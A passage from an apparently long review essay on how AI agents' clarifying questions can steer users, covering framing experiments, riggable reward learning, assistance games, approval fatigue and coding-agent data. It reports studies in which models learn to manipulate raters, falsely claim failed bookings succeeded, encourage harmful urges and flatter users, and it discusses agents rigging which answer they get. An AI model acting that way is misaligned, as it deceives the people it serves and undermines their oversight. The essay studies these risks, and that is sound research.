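An owner who wants to keep one contract could say so in reply to any of these questions, but only by rejecting part of the question. A busy owner may just pick one of the options. The second version treats even an owner who is away from the desk and doesn't reply as having decided to delete. An agent that benefits from one of the answers would have a reason to word its question to favor that answer, but a well-meaning agent can steer people in the same ways by accident.

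Loaded wording also makes an answer less valuable. In the earlier example, the agent assigns a 70 percent probability to the owner having meant "archive", and a truthful answer is worth 6. Suppose it asks, "Shall I keep your files safe in the archive?" An owner who wants this says yes, but an owner who wants the files deleted says so only half the time, because the question makes deletion sound reckless. The answer is then worth only 3, since it reveals only half of the cases in which the agent should delete. After a yes, the agent should raise its probability for "archive" to 82 percent, but an agent that ignores the effect of its own wording will raise it to 100 percent.

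### The same paths, a different question

Developers who train an AI on people's rankings have to assume something about how people compare the examples, or the AI may learn the wrong goal. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit the assumption, instead of the other way round. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

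Their participants compared paths taken by a delivery van in a simple game. The van loses points for each move, gains a few for collecting coins and gains many for reaching its destination. Someone might prefer the path with the higher score so far, which the researchers call *partial return*, or the path with less *regret*, meaning that its moves have given up less of the best possible final score. The two standards conflict when a van collects coins while driving away from its destination.

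In one experiment, researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules and changed only the question. One group of nine saw "Which path do you prefer?" Two other groups of nine saw questions meant to favour a particular standard for judging the paths. Each person compared 50 pairs of paths.

| Question | Standard it was meant to favour | Answers fitting that standard | Same, with the neutral question |
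|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | 65.2% | 54.8% |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 68.7% | 69.9% |

The rise of about 10 percentage points for partial return was statistically significant, but the change for regret was not. The tests compared individual answers, though, and with only nine people in a group, one or two unusual participants could account for much of the difference. The question about decision-making may have had little effect because most people already judged the paths that way.

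Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, and tested new groups of ten. They asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider both the score so far and the van's prospects from where it ended up. The answers shifted significantly towards regret, but not significantly towards that standard. The researchers had chosen the wording of their original questions carefully, by ranking candidates and voting, so even people who try to steer an answer may not know which way their question will shift it.

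Training people had a stronger effect than changing the question. After ten people learned and practised judging paths by partial return (the score so far), 75.5 percent of their answers fitted that standard, compared with 53.7 percent in an untrained group. People will evidently apply a standard they only half accept. When asked how often they agreed that a higher partial return made a path better, the trained group averaged only 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

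The researchers see this influence as useful and argue that it changes how people use their goals to compare paths without changing the goals themselves. The wording that favoured partial return also helped the system more often learn goals that led to good driving. The file agent could similarly ask, "Which of these folders would you need if the client called tomorrow?", since the answer is easier to interpret than a general preference. But the researchers knew what a good path was because they had taught the scoring themselves. Nobody has taught the owner how to score a folder, and the agent's question may supply a standard that the owner would not have chosen.

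### Checking less after answering

Answering a question can also change how carefully people look at the result. *Is That Clear?* reports an experiment in which 180 people each made three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, from a set of six that included buying earbuds, renting a flat and arranging a group dinner. Half got a recommendation straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each decision came with three firm requirements, and two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of those requirements.

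In the smart lock scenario, for example, the assistant could ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves. The faulty recommendation respected their answer but gave a two-week delivery time, when the lock had to be installed within one week.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
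| Faulty recommendations where the person named the error | 38% | 30% |
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the assistant, although 81 percent of those who answered them agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more. The drop in named errors, from 38 to 30 percent, could be due to chance.

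The difference was clearer among people who had answered questions. They named 23 percent of the errors in the parts of the recommendation that the questions had covered, and 37 percent of the errors elsewhere. The researchers placed each error equally often in covered and uncovered parts, so the gap wasn't due to the covered errors being harder to spot. But the covered parts also matched the preferences people had just stated, while the other parts followed a preference picked at random. People may have looked harder at the parts that suited them less, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of being asked. Participants also didn't have to use the recommended lock or live in the recommended flat.

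Some of the extra acceptance is a benefit, because people asked for fewer changes based on taste. The danger is that a question about one thing seems to settle another. For example, an owner who has just discussed whether to archive or delete files may not look closely at which files the agent has selected. The researchers suggest that an assistant should run extra checks on the parts of a task it has asked about.

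### The case for shaping preferences

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that agents should do more to influence what people want, because people often don't know enough to have a preference. Someone buying hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, a feature of the sole that affects which ground is safe to walk on, and so be unable to say how deep the lugs should be. In this view, an agent that only asks questions wrongly assumes that its user is an expert.

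Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories of preference from economics. People can state some preferences, such as a price limit, as soon as somebody asks. They recognise others only when they see examples. For the rest, such as a choice between two unfamiliar fabrics, they need an explanation.

To test this, the researchers had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them ten questions about features such as the collar and the material. Participants could answer, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for examples or an explanation. All of them asked for help at least once. They then stated a preference in 85 percent of the cases where they asked for examples and 75 percent of those where they asked for an explanation.

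This is good evidence that people lack ready answers, although the sample was small, young and recruited by word of mouth. It doesn't show that the help led people to preferences that suited them, because the researchers counted any written answer as a preference and did not test whether other examples would have produced other answers. For instance, if an assistant illustrates collars with one attractive turtleneck and two shabby crew necks, many people will say they like turtlenecks.

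Saracay and colleagues also built CoShop, a test in which agents help simulated shoppers who start out aware of only a few of their preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94 percent of the time when it had the full list of preferences. When it had to draw them out in up to five turns, the shopper ended up with the right item only 28 percent of the time. None of the five models volunteered explanations of technical features. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones raised its success rate from 36 to 46 percent, so part of the problem was that agents told shoppers too little about the examples they showed.

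But each simulated shopper has a target item from the start, and that item determines every preference the shopper can form. A one-sided explanation of a fabric reveals the same preference as a fair one. The test can therefore reward an agent for helping people form preferences, but it can't penalise the agent for pushing them towards the wrong ones.

### Telling help from steering

A good explanation and a loaded phrase can both change someone's answer. A walker who learns that lug depth affects safety gains a reason they can check and weigh against the price. A student who reads that 400 of 600 people will die learns nothing that "200 will be saved" did not already imply. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person would give the same answer if the question were worded differently but just as accurately. Another is to ask whether they would stand by their answer after seeing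 the other wording.

Neither test is perfect. An agent can steer the owner with true statements by choosing which to mention, for instance by describing the cost of storage in detail and the risk of losing a contract in half a sentence. Wording can also carry information. Holmes and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people valued a basketball player more if he "made 60%" of his free throws than if he "missed 40%". People apparently inferred from the wording whether he was better or worse than average, and the effect disappeared among those who knew a lot about basketball. Such an inference is reasonable if the speaker chose the words for a reason. But if a language model happened to write "clean up" instead of "delete", the owner may infer a judgment that the agent never made.

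Sometimes several fair questions would each produce a different answer. The agent should then treat the answer it gets as provisional and prefer an action it can undo, because the owner might later decide differently.

### Safeguards

An open question, such as "What would you like me to do with these files?", lists no options and sets no order. But it works only if the owner already knows what they want and can say it, which Saracay and colleagues doubt. Describing a situation in their own words first may not protect people from the influence of later wording. In the crash experiments, people who wrote longer descriptions were less likely to give higher speeds for "smashed". But when Holmes and colleagues randomly assigned people to write a description or to list countries and their capitals, the task did not significantly change the verb's effect. Perhaps the people who wrote more had paid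 more attention to the video.

Another option is to learn from people's choices instead of their statements. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then make 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices correctly 65 percent of the time with no information about the person, 71 percent with the written instructions and 74 percent with the earlier choices. Two earlier choices from the more revealing pairs worked about as well as the instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions itself, based on a person's choices, its accuracy was 73 percent. Written instructions could therefore convey nearly all of the useful information in the choices, but people left some of it out.

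The advantage of choices is small, and the design may have favoured them, because the researchers measured success using more choices of the same kind. Framing can affect choices too, as Tversky and Kahneman found with students. The file agent could show the owner a few pairs of folders and ask which in each to delete, but if all the folders hold old drafts, it will learn nothing about contracts. An agent also cannot rely on people to pick the better method. Among participants for whom one method worked better, 56 percent picked it, which is not reliably more than chance.

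Shuffling the options helps mainly when developers collect many answers, because over thousands of answers much of the effect of order can cancel out. Saracay and colleagues shuffled the recommended items so that their simulated shopper would not favour a position in the list. An owner who answers once still sees only one order, so shuffling only randomises which options that order favours.

In a single question, the agent can describe what each option keeps and what it loses: "Archiving keeps all 340 files but frees no space. Deleting frees the space but can't be undone." It can also offer "something else" and "I'm not sure", as the sweater survey did with its requests for help, so that it doesn't mistake a forced choice for a firm preference. Asking again in different words would show whether the answer is stable, but it would interrupt the user again.

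An agent that knows both what a person said and what they chose still has to decide what to do when the two conflict. Ellis and Huang gave models both kinds of information and examined cases where they pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the written instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time, so if an owner gave two agents the same answers, one could still archive the files while the other deleted them.

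## When an agent gains from a particular answer

A well-meaning agent can steer a person's answer by accident, but some agents have a reason to steer it. If a developer scores the file agent on how well it achieves whatever goal it learns from people's answers, the agent scores higher when an answer sets an easy goal than when it sets a hard one. The agent can often influence which answer it gets.

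Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) lists ways an agent could get the answer it gains from. The agent could choose whom to ask, or wait until the person is tired. It could use leading questions or deliberately ambiguous language. In an extreme case, it could bribe or threaten the person.

The agent could also avoid asking. In Armstrong's example, borrowed from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, an agent thinks it equally likely that its purpose is to bake cakes or to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death earns one point under the matching purpose. The agent foresees that if it asks, the answer will be "cake", which would leave it with one point. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and gets half credit for three deaths, or 1.5 points, so it kills three people. The design is flawed because the agent's goal doesn't change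 until somebody gives the answer, even though the agent can already predict it.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this problem precisely. It treats learning as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible goal, based on the full history of what an agent did and saw. A policy is the agent's way of choosing its actions.

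Learning is *unriggable* if no policy changes its expected result. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of the possible goals after history *h*, weighted by their learned probabilities. Then the sum

Σ *P*(*h* | π) *e*(*h*)

over all histories must be the same for every policy π, and this must also hold from any point partway through. If some policy changes the sum, the learning is *riggable*.

Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends on the environment alone, so that the agent's actions only help it discover which environment it is in:

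*P*(goal | *h*) = Σ *P*(goal | μ) *P*(μ | *h*),

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ.

Suppose the file agent works for two managers, Dana and Lee, and adopts the goal of whichever one it asks first. Dana would tell it to archive everything, a quick job worth 10 points. Lee would tell it to sort the files by client, a slow job worth 4 points. If the agent knows this, it will ask Dana first.

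An agent that already knows how Dana and Lee would answer rigs the result when it chooses whom to ask. The probability that it ends up with Dana's goal is 1 if it asks Dana and 0 if it asks Lee, so the expected result depends on its policy. It also learns nothing from the answer.

The same rule would be harmless if both managers were passing on a single decision their director had already made. The agent would learn the same answer from either manager, so the learning would be uninfluenceable.

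Learning can also be unriggable without being uninfluenceable. Suppose each manager is equally likely to request either job, independently of the other manager. The agent then has a 50 percent chance of getting each goal whichever manager it asks, so the learning is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because when the managers disagree, the goal depends on which one the agent asks.

Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, because an agent that is only finding out facts cannot expect to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. An unriggable process can still be influenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues proved that some uninfluenceable process has the same expected goals, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The two processes then lead to the same best behaviour, though the goals in the uninfluenceable one can be strange, such as one and a half times one goal minus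 half of another.

Unriggable learning can therefore still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and its goal is to make its own side win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. The chance of each goal stays at one half, but the agent will make the swap because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning it.

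### Doing worse by every goal

Suppose the agent loses 1 point for reaching Dana, whichever goal is correct. If it asks nobody, it treats the two goals as equally likely.

| What the agent does | Score by Dana's goal | Score by Lee's goal | Score the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks Dana, then archives | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| Archives without asking | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Asks Lee, then sorts | 0 | 4 | 4 |

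The agent asks Dana, even though archiving without asking would have scored a full point higher under both Dana's goal and Lee's. It already knows how the conversation will end, but it asks because the easy goal counts only if the conversation takes place.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They proved that an agent with unriggable learning never does this if it follows its best policy. If the learning is riggable, the goals can always be reassigned so that the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable agent may therefore behave sensibly on a particular task, but only because of how rewards happen to be assigned in that task.

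The agent can also go wrong by not asking. If both managers would request sorting, asking Lee is worth 4 and asking Dana 3. But the agent estimates that archiving without asking is worth 5, so it archives, which neither manager wanted.

Armstrong and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour in small simulated agents. An agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. It learned which career was right by asking a parent, and each move took 0.1 off its score. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent went to ask her anyway and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money. The agent valued this outcome at 4.9, but its score under the correct goal was −0.1.

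### Why a fixed hidden goal removes the incentive

In a correctly specified assistance game, the learning is uninfluenceable because the person's intent is fixed before the agent acts, and the agent's reward depends on that intent rather than on the agent's beliefs about it.

Suppose the right job is fixed before the agent asks, and is equally likely to be archiving, worth 10, or sorting, worth 4. Doing the wrong job is worth nothing. Archiving without asking is worth 5 on average. A truthful answer raises the average to 7, so the agent should ask if asking reduces the value by less than 2. The agent would prefer the right job to be archiving, the easy one, but hearing "archive" from someone who always says "archive" gives it no evidence. If it is sure that an honest manager would say "sort", it already believes that sorting is the goal, so it gains nothing by avoiding the manager.

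The agent may still influence people in such a game. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where their actions reveal more about what they want. The steering changes what people do but not the goal the robot is trying to discover.

A fixed goal doesn't guarantee honesty, however. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither the user nor the assistant sees everything. In one example, a user is choosing between two computers that are both built for ordinary processing. The assistant makes one look like a graphics machine so that the user's choice will show which kind to book for later jobs. The assistant shares the user's goal completely, but it asks its question by presenting a false choice.

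An assistant may also withhold information from a user who makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues imagine someone choosing between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, and the worse one is worth nothing. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better setting. In their model, people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With one choice of error rate, the user's expected value is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant shows the summary.

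Emmons and colleagues proved that if both players can send each other unlimited messages without penalty, there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant doesn't hide or distort anything. But they point out that real messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

### Changing preferences and wrong models

An agent again has an incentive to steer the person if the person's preferences can change and the agent's reward changes with them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But that first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each later showing. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them,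 its total is positive from the third showing on, even though the original Bob would have objected.

An assistance game would have the same flaw if its reward followed the owner's current wishes. An owner who has never decided what counts as "old" may form a preference in reply to the agent's question, and the agent would gain by asking whichever question produces the preference that is easier to satisfy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) predicts, but does not measure, a slower version called "preference laundering", in which a personalised system shifts its users' wishes towards its own ends while seeming to serve them.

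A wrong model of the person can have the same effect even when preferences stay fixed. Owners who want their files archived will say yes to the loaded question about keeping files safe in the archive, but so will half of those who want deletion. An agent that starts out 70 percent sure the owner wants archiving should expect a yes 85 percent of the time. If it accounts for the wording, its average belief after the reply is still 70 percent. If it treats every yes as proof that the owner wants archiving, the average rises to 85 percent. An agent that can predict the replies but takes them at face value can therefore raise its average belief by 15 points just by asking this question, and will do so if archiving is the easier job.

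Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found flaws in all of them. Some rewarded the system for influencing the person in ways they might not want, and others were so cautious that in many situations the system could only do nothing.

### Evidence from trained models

In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that language models could learn to manipulate the people who rate them (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, on simulated users' approval and disapproval.

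A model can learn to use questions to avoid a bad rating. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to give the model lower ratings when it admitted this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user by asking, for example, whether they were sure about New York in this weather. Sometimes it ignored the failure and asked the user for more information.

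In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about harmful urges. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their urges, while treating nearly everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change.

These results show what training can produce when the feedback is exploitable, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the models are now old.

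OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a later case involving real users. An April update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Users who tried the model before launch had seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Because the company had changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

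In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained Llama models to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1 percent of messages. In a comparison of three versions with live users, giving these reactions a small weight in training raised their rate by 9.7 percent. A larger weight raised it by 28 percent but lowered the model's helpfulness scores more. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts when closing a conversation, so the model had learned to prompt hearts without being more useful.

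Users may also approve of replies that leave them worse off. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received more thumbs-ups than average. Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, with comments like "it wasn't me".

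Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to predict which replies people prefer sometimes favoured the more harmful reply. Their data cannot show that training on approval caused the behaviour, and they note that some people may want to defer to an AI.

These studies show that models can learn to win approval, and that approval is an unreliable guide to what is good for people. None of them trained a model on a goal it had learned by asking, and they do not show that current models choose their clarifying questions to get easy answers.

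### Fixing the goal's source in advance

One remedy is to define the goal by something the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a goal written in an envelope. If the agent must pursue the goal that somebody wrote there an hour ago, it can't change that goal. If it must pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. But when the agent must pursue what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched it on, writing in the envelope doesn't change its goal.

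In the example of the two managers, the agent's goal could be whatever Dana would say if the agent asked her a standard question on Monday morning. The agent then gains nothing by asking a different manager or choosing a better moment to ask. If it can already predict Dana's answer, it doesn't need to ask her.

This requires the designers to choose the right person and question in advance, and to define "Dana" and "ask" precisely enough that the agent can't satisfy the definitions some other way. It also makes later correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. But much of the appeal of asking is that people can correct the agent along the way.

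Carroll and colleagues add that an agent may serve an early wish too faithfully. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

### Scoring questions apart from results

Developers could instead reward a question for how much it reveals about what the person wants, regardless of how easy the resulting task is. Dana's 10 points would then give the agent no reason to prefer her. This is easiest with simulated users, as in CLEAT, because their goals are fixed before the conversation and the agent can't gain reward by asking questions that change them. Developers have no record of what a real owner intends.

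The agent should not judge its own questions. An agent that took every yes as certain would rate the loaded question about keeping files safe as excellent, because owners nearly always say yes to it. A developer could test for this by having someone ask the owner again in different words. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) takes a similar approach to manipulation in general, measuring how readily a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether they work on people. A question could fail a test for manipulative tactics even if the owner was happy with the result.

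Removing the agent's stake in the answer stops it from rigging the answer, but also removes its own reason to ask. Armstrong designed an "indifferent" agent of this kind, which gains nothing by encouraging or preventing a change in its goal. Scoring only the immediate effect of each action doesn't reliably prevent steering either. Carroll and colleagues note that a system with no concern for the future may still show people clickbait.

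### Having a neutral party phrase the question

A separate model or person with nothing to gain from the answer could write the question. This would help against loaded wording, but the agent could still rig the result by choosing whom to ask, as in the case of the two managers. The neutral party would also have to decide who receives the question and when.

The evidence on outside checks is indirect and mixed. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced bad behaviour, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge was less likely to catch.

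A neutral writer that depended on the agent for its facts would face a similar difficulty. An agent seeking permission to delete a folder could describe it as "old drafts" without mentioning the signed contract inside, and the writer would then ask a fair question about old drafts. To prevent that, the writer would have to look through the files itself, repeating much of the agent's work.

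## When asking defeats the purpose of delegating

People delegate work to save time and attention. An agent can use up both by asking many questions, even if each one is fair, clear and worth asking.

Answering a question about the project files may take the owner only a minute, but the owner also has to stop other work, remember what the file job was about, and then return to the other work. If returning takes five minutes, five one-minute questions spread over an afternoon take up half an hour. Waiting for an answer can also delay the job. If the agent asks something two minutes into a twenty-minute job, just after the owner has gone into a two-hour meeting, the job takes more than two hours. By then the owner may have forgotten which drafts the agent is asking about, and may simply guess. People may also answer less carefully as the questions mount up, which makes later answers less useful.

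### One summary or a thousand items

Seth Herd, who proposed "do what I mean and check", expects checking to add very little work, because the AI only has to summarise its plan briefly and ask for approval when the plan would have large effects. This seems right for a single plan. If a job would take the owner an hour, spending a minute on a summary still saves them nearly all of that time.

Arbital's list of ways that checking can fail includes a worse case, in which the AI flags so many possibly harmful actions, and ranks them so badly, that one time in ten the harmful one is not among the first thousand. At five seconds each, a user would spend 83 minutes reviewing a thousand items and, in those cases, still not reach the harmful one.

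Herd's check is quick because a summary leaves out almost everything. The owner can read "I'll delete 340 files from eight finished projects" in a few seconds, but it doesn't mention the signed contract. A full list would include it, but at ten seconds per file the owner would need nearly an hour, possibly longer than it would take to clear the folders by hand. A short check protects the owner only if the agent can tell which items to include, and the agents that Tang and colleagues tested were poor at picking out what mattered.

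### Questions in everyday coding work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 user sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and sorted them by the complexity of the user's goal. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic also had Claude identify why it had stopped working, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. These were the common reasons:

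| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13 percent are plainly clarifying questions, though some of the choices between approaches probably also depended on what the user meant. The most common reason users interrupted Claude, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Perhaps Claude should have asked in some of those cases.

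People with around 750 sessions let Claude run without approving any of its actions in more than 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for people with fewer than 50 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

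Other explanations are possible. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. Claude Code also asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings, so part of the rise may only reflect users eventually changing them. And those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

The figures also don't measure whether Claude asked good questions. Anthropic warns that Claude may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may have affected how often it stopped. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations to check it. The data cover one company's product between late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly all of the work was software. The owner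 of a cleared-out folder can't test for a misunderstanding the way a programmer often can by running the code.

### How many questions help

Two studies have measured how results change as an agent asks more. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite real software issues to leave out some of the information. One model asked all its questions at the start, GPT-5 answered them from the full issue, and a separate coding agent then did the work. The table shows the results for 250 issues.

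| Who wrote the questions | Average number of questions | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained for the purpose | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 0 | 41.6% |

The small model did about as well as GPT-5, solving only three more issues, but it asked about 40% fewer questions. It asked more often for error messages and other evidence of what had gone wrong, the details most closely associated with success. When all its candidate questions were poor, it sometimes asked none.

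In a separate analysis, success levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, and a smaller share of the questions asked for information in the full issue. This is a correlation, and the vaguest issues may have drawn the most questions. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained a version of the small model without rewarding it for asking answerable questions. It asked 2.5 questions per issue, and the agent solved 24.4 percent of issues, hardly more than with no questions at all. A user can answer "Which version of Python do you have?" but probably not "In what order does the middleware run?" The researchers think that questions like the second do harm by filling the agent's instructions with useless text.

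*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found more benefit in asking. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had to turn vague requests into database queries. For example, a user might ask it to rank a company's products without saying whether to use sales or price. The main set had 171 requests, with an average of 3.6 marked ambiguities each, and another copy of Claude played the user. Left to decide for itself, the agent asked 2.3 questions per request and got 74 percent of the queries right. It got 65 percent right when told to ask two questions and 89 percent right when told to ask ten.

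The agent usually stopped asking too early. Even when told to plan its questions in advance, it planned an average of 4.1 and asked only 3.3. After a few answers, it often became confident and wrote the query without deciding that the remaining questions were unnecessary.

Asking ten questions was still wasteful. On average, 4.8 of them concerned marked ambiguities, 2.9 concerned things that weren't critical, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. Some of the 4.8 must have overlapped, since the average request had only 3.6 ambiguities to ask about. Going from two questions to ten produced 24 more correct queries per 100 requests but took about 750 more questions, or roughly 31 for each extra correct query. That many questions might be worthwhile for a company's annual accounts, but not for a quick lookup.

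Li and colleagues therefore kept the agent's planned questions in a separate list and did not let it submit a query until it had asked or deliberately dropped each one. Accuracy rose to 81 percent, with 4.2 questions per request. On a second set of 225 requests, the list raised the number of questions from 2.0 to 3.6 but left accuracy at 67 percent. The agent still addressed more of the ambiguities, so fewer of its correct answers depended on a lucky guess.

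More questions kept helping in the second study partly because of its design. Li and colleagues used only requests that the agent could solve once it had every clarification, while the coding agent failed on most issues even with full information. In both studies, a language model played the user, so the questions interrupted no one's work. A person might read the tenth question less carefully than the first.

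### Approval fatigue

People can respond carelessly to repeated permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the prompts asking whether Claude may take an action. A high rate is to be expected because most of those actions are probably safe, but Anthropic suspected that many people had stopped reading the prompts.

In one study, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

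Repetition evidently made people less careful, but it can't be the whole explanation, because five out of six missed the dangerous command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have felt they had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts with its own product.

That product, auto mode, uses a separate program to check each action and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the gap may partly reflect differences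 in their work. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant approvals, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

A program that checks an agent's actions can take over many permission prompts, but not clarifying questions. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The checker blocked it because the role didn't match the request. But if an owner says "clear out the old project files", both archiving and deleting match the request, and a checker is no better than the agent at determining which one the owner meant.

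People may also answer clarifying questions with more care than permission prompts, because they can't answer "archive or delete?" with an automatic yes. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. They probably read plans more closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. But if an agent phrases its question as "I'll archive these, OK?", people can approve it as automatically as they would a permission prompt.

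### The developers' written rules

OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* told the assistant to identify actions that are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they have to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't address.

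Under the changes described in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a model should cover all readings of an ambiguous request where it can. It should check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It may predict what a user would eventually decide, but must not treat the prediction "as a decision the user has already made". This limits how far an agent can follow Christiano's earlier suggestion of saving people trouble by predicting their answers.

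Anthropic's constitution says that stopping to wait for a person can take a lot of time on a long autonomous task. It says Claude should look for ways to avoid this delay, such as asking someone its question while it carries on working, or making its choices clear and reversible. It also says that pausing just before a potentially destructive action is most likely to be worth the delay.

Both companies leave the model to judge how many questions are too many. A model can't easily do this if it sees only its own conversation, because the same person may be answering several other agents.

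### Many agents and one person

Suppose each step of a job has a 1 percent chance of raising a question that only the owner can answer. A 10-step job then has a 90 percent chance of finishing without a question, and a 100-step job has a 37 percent chance. A 1,000-step job raises ten questions on average and will almost never finish without one.

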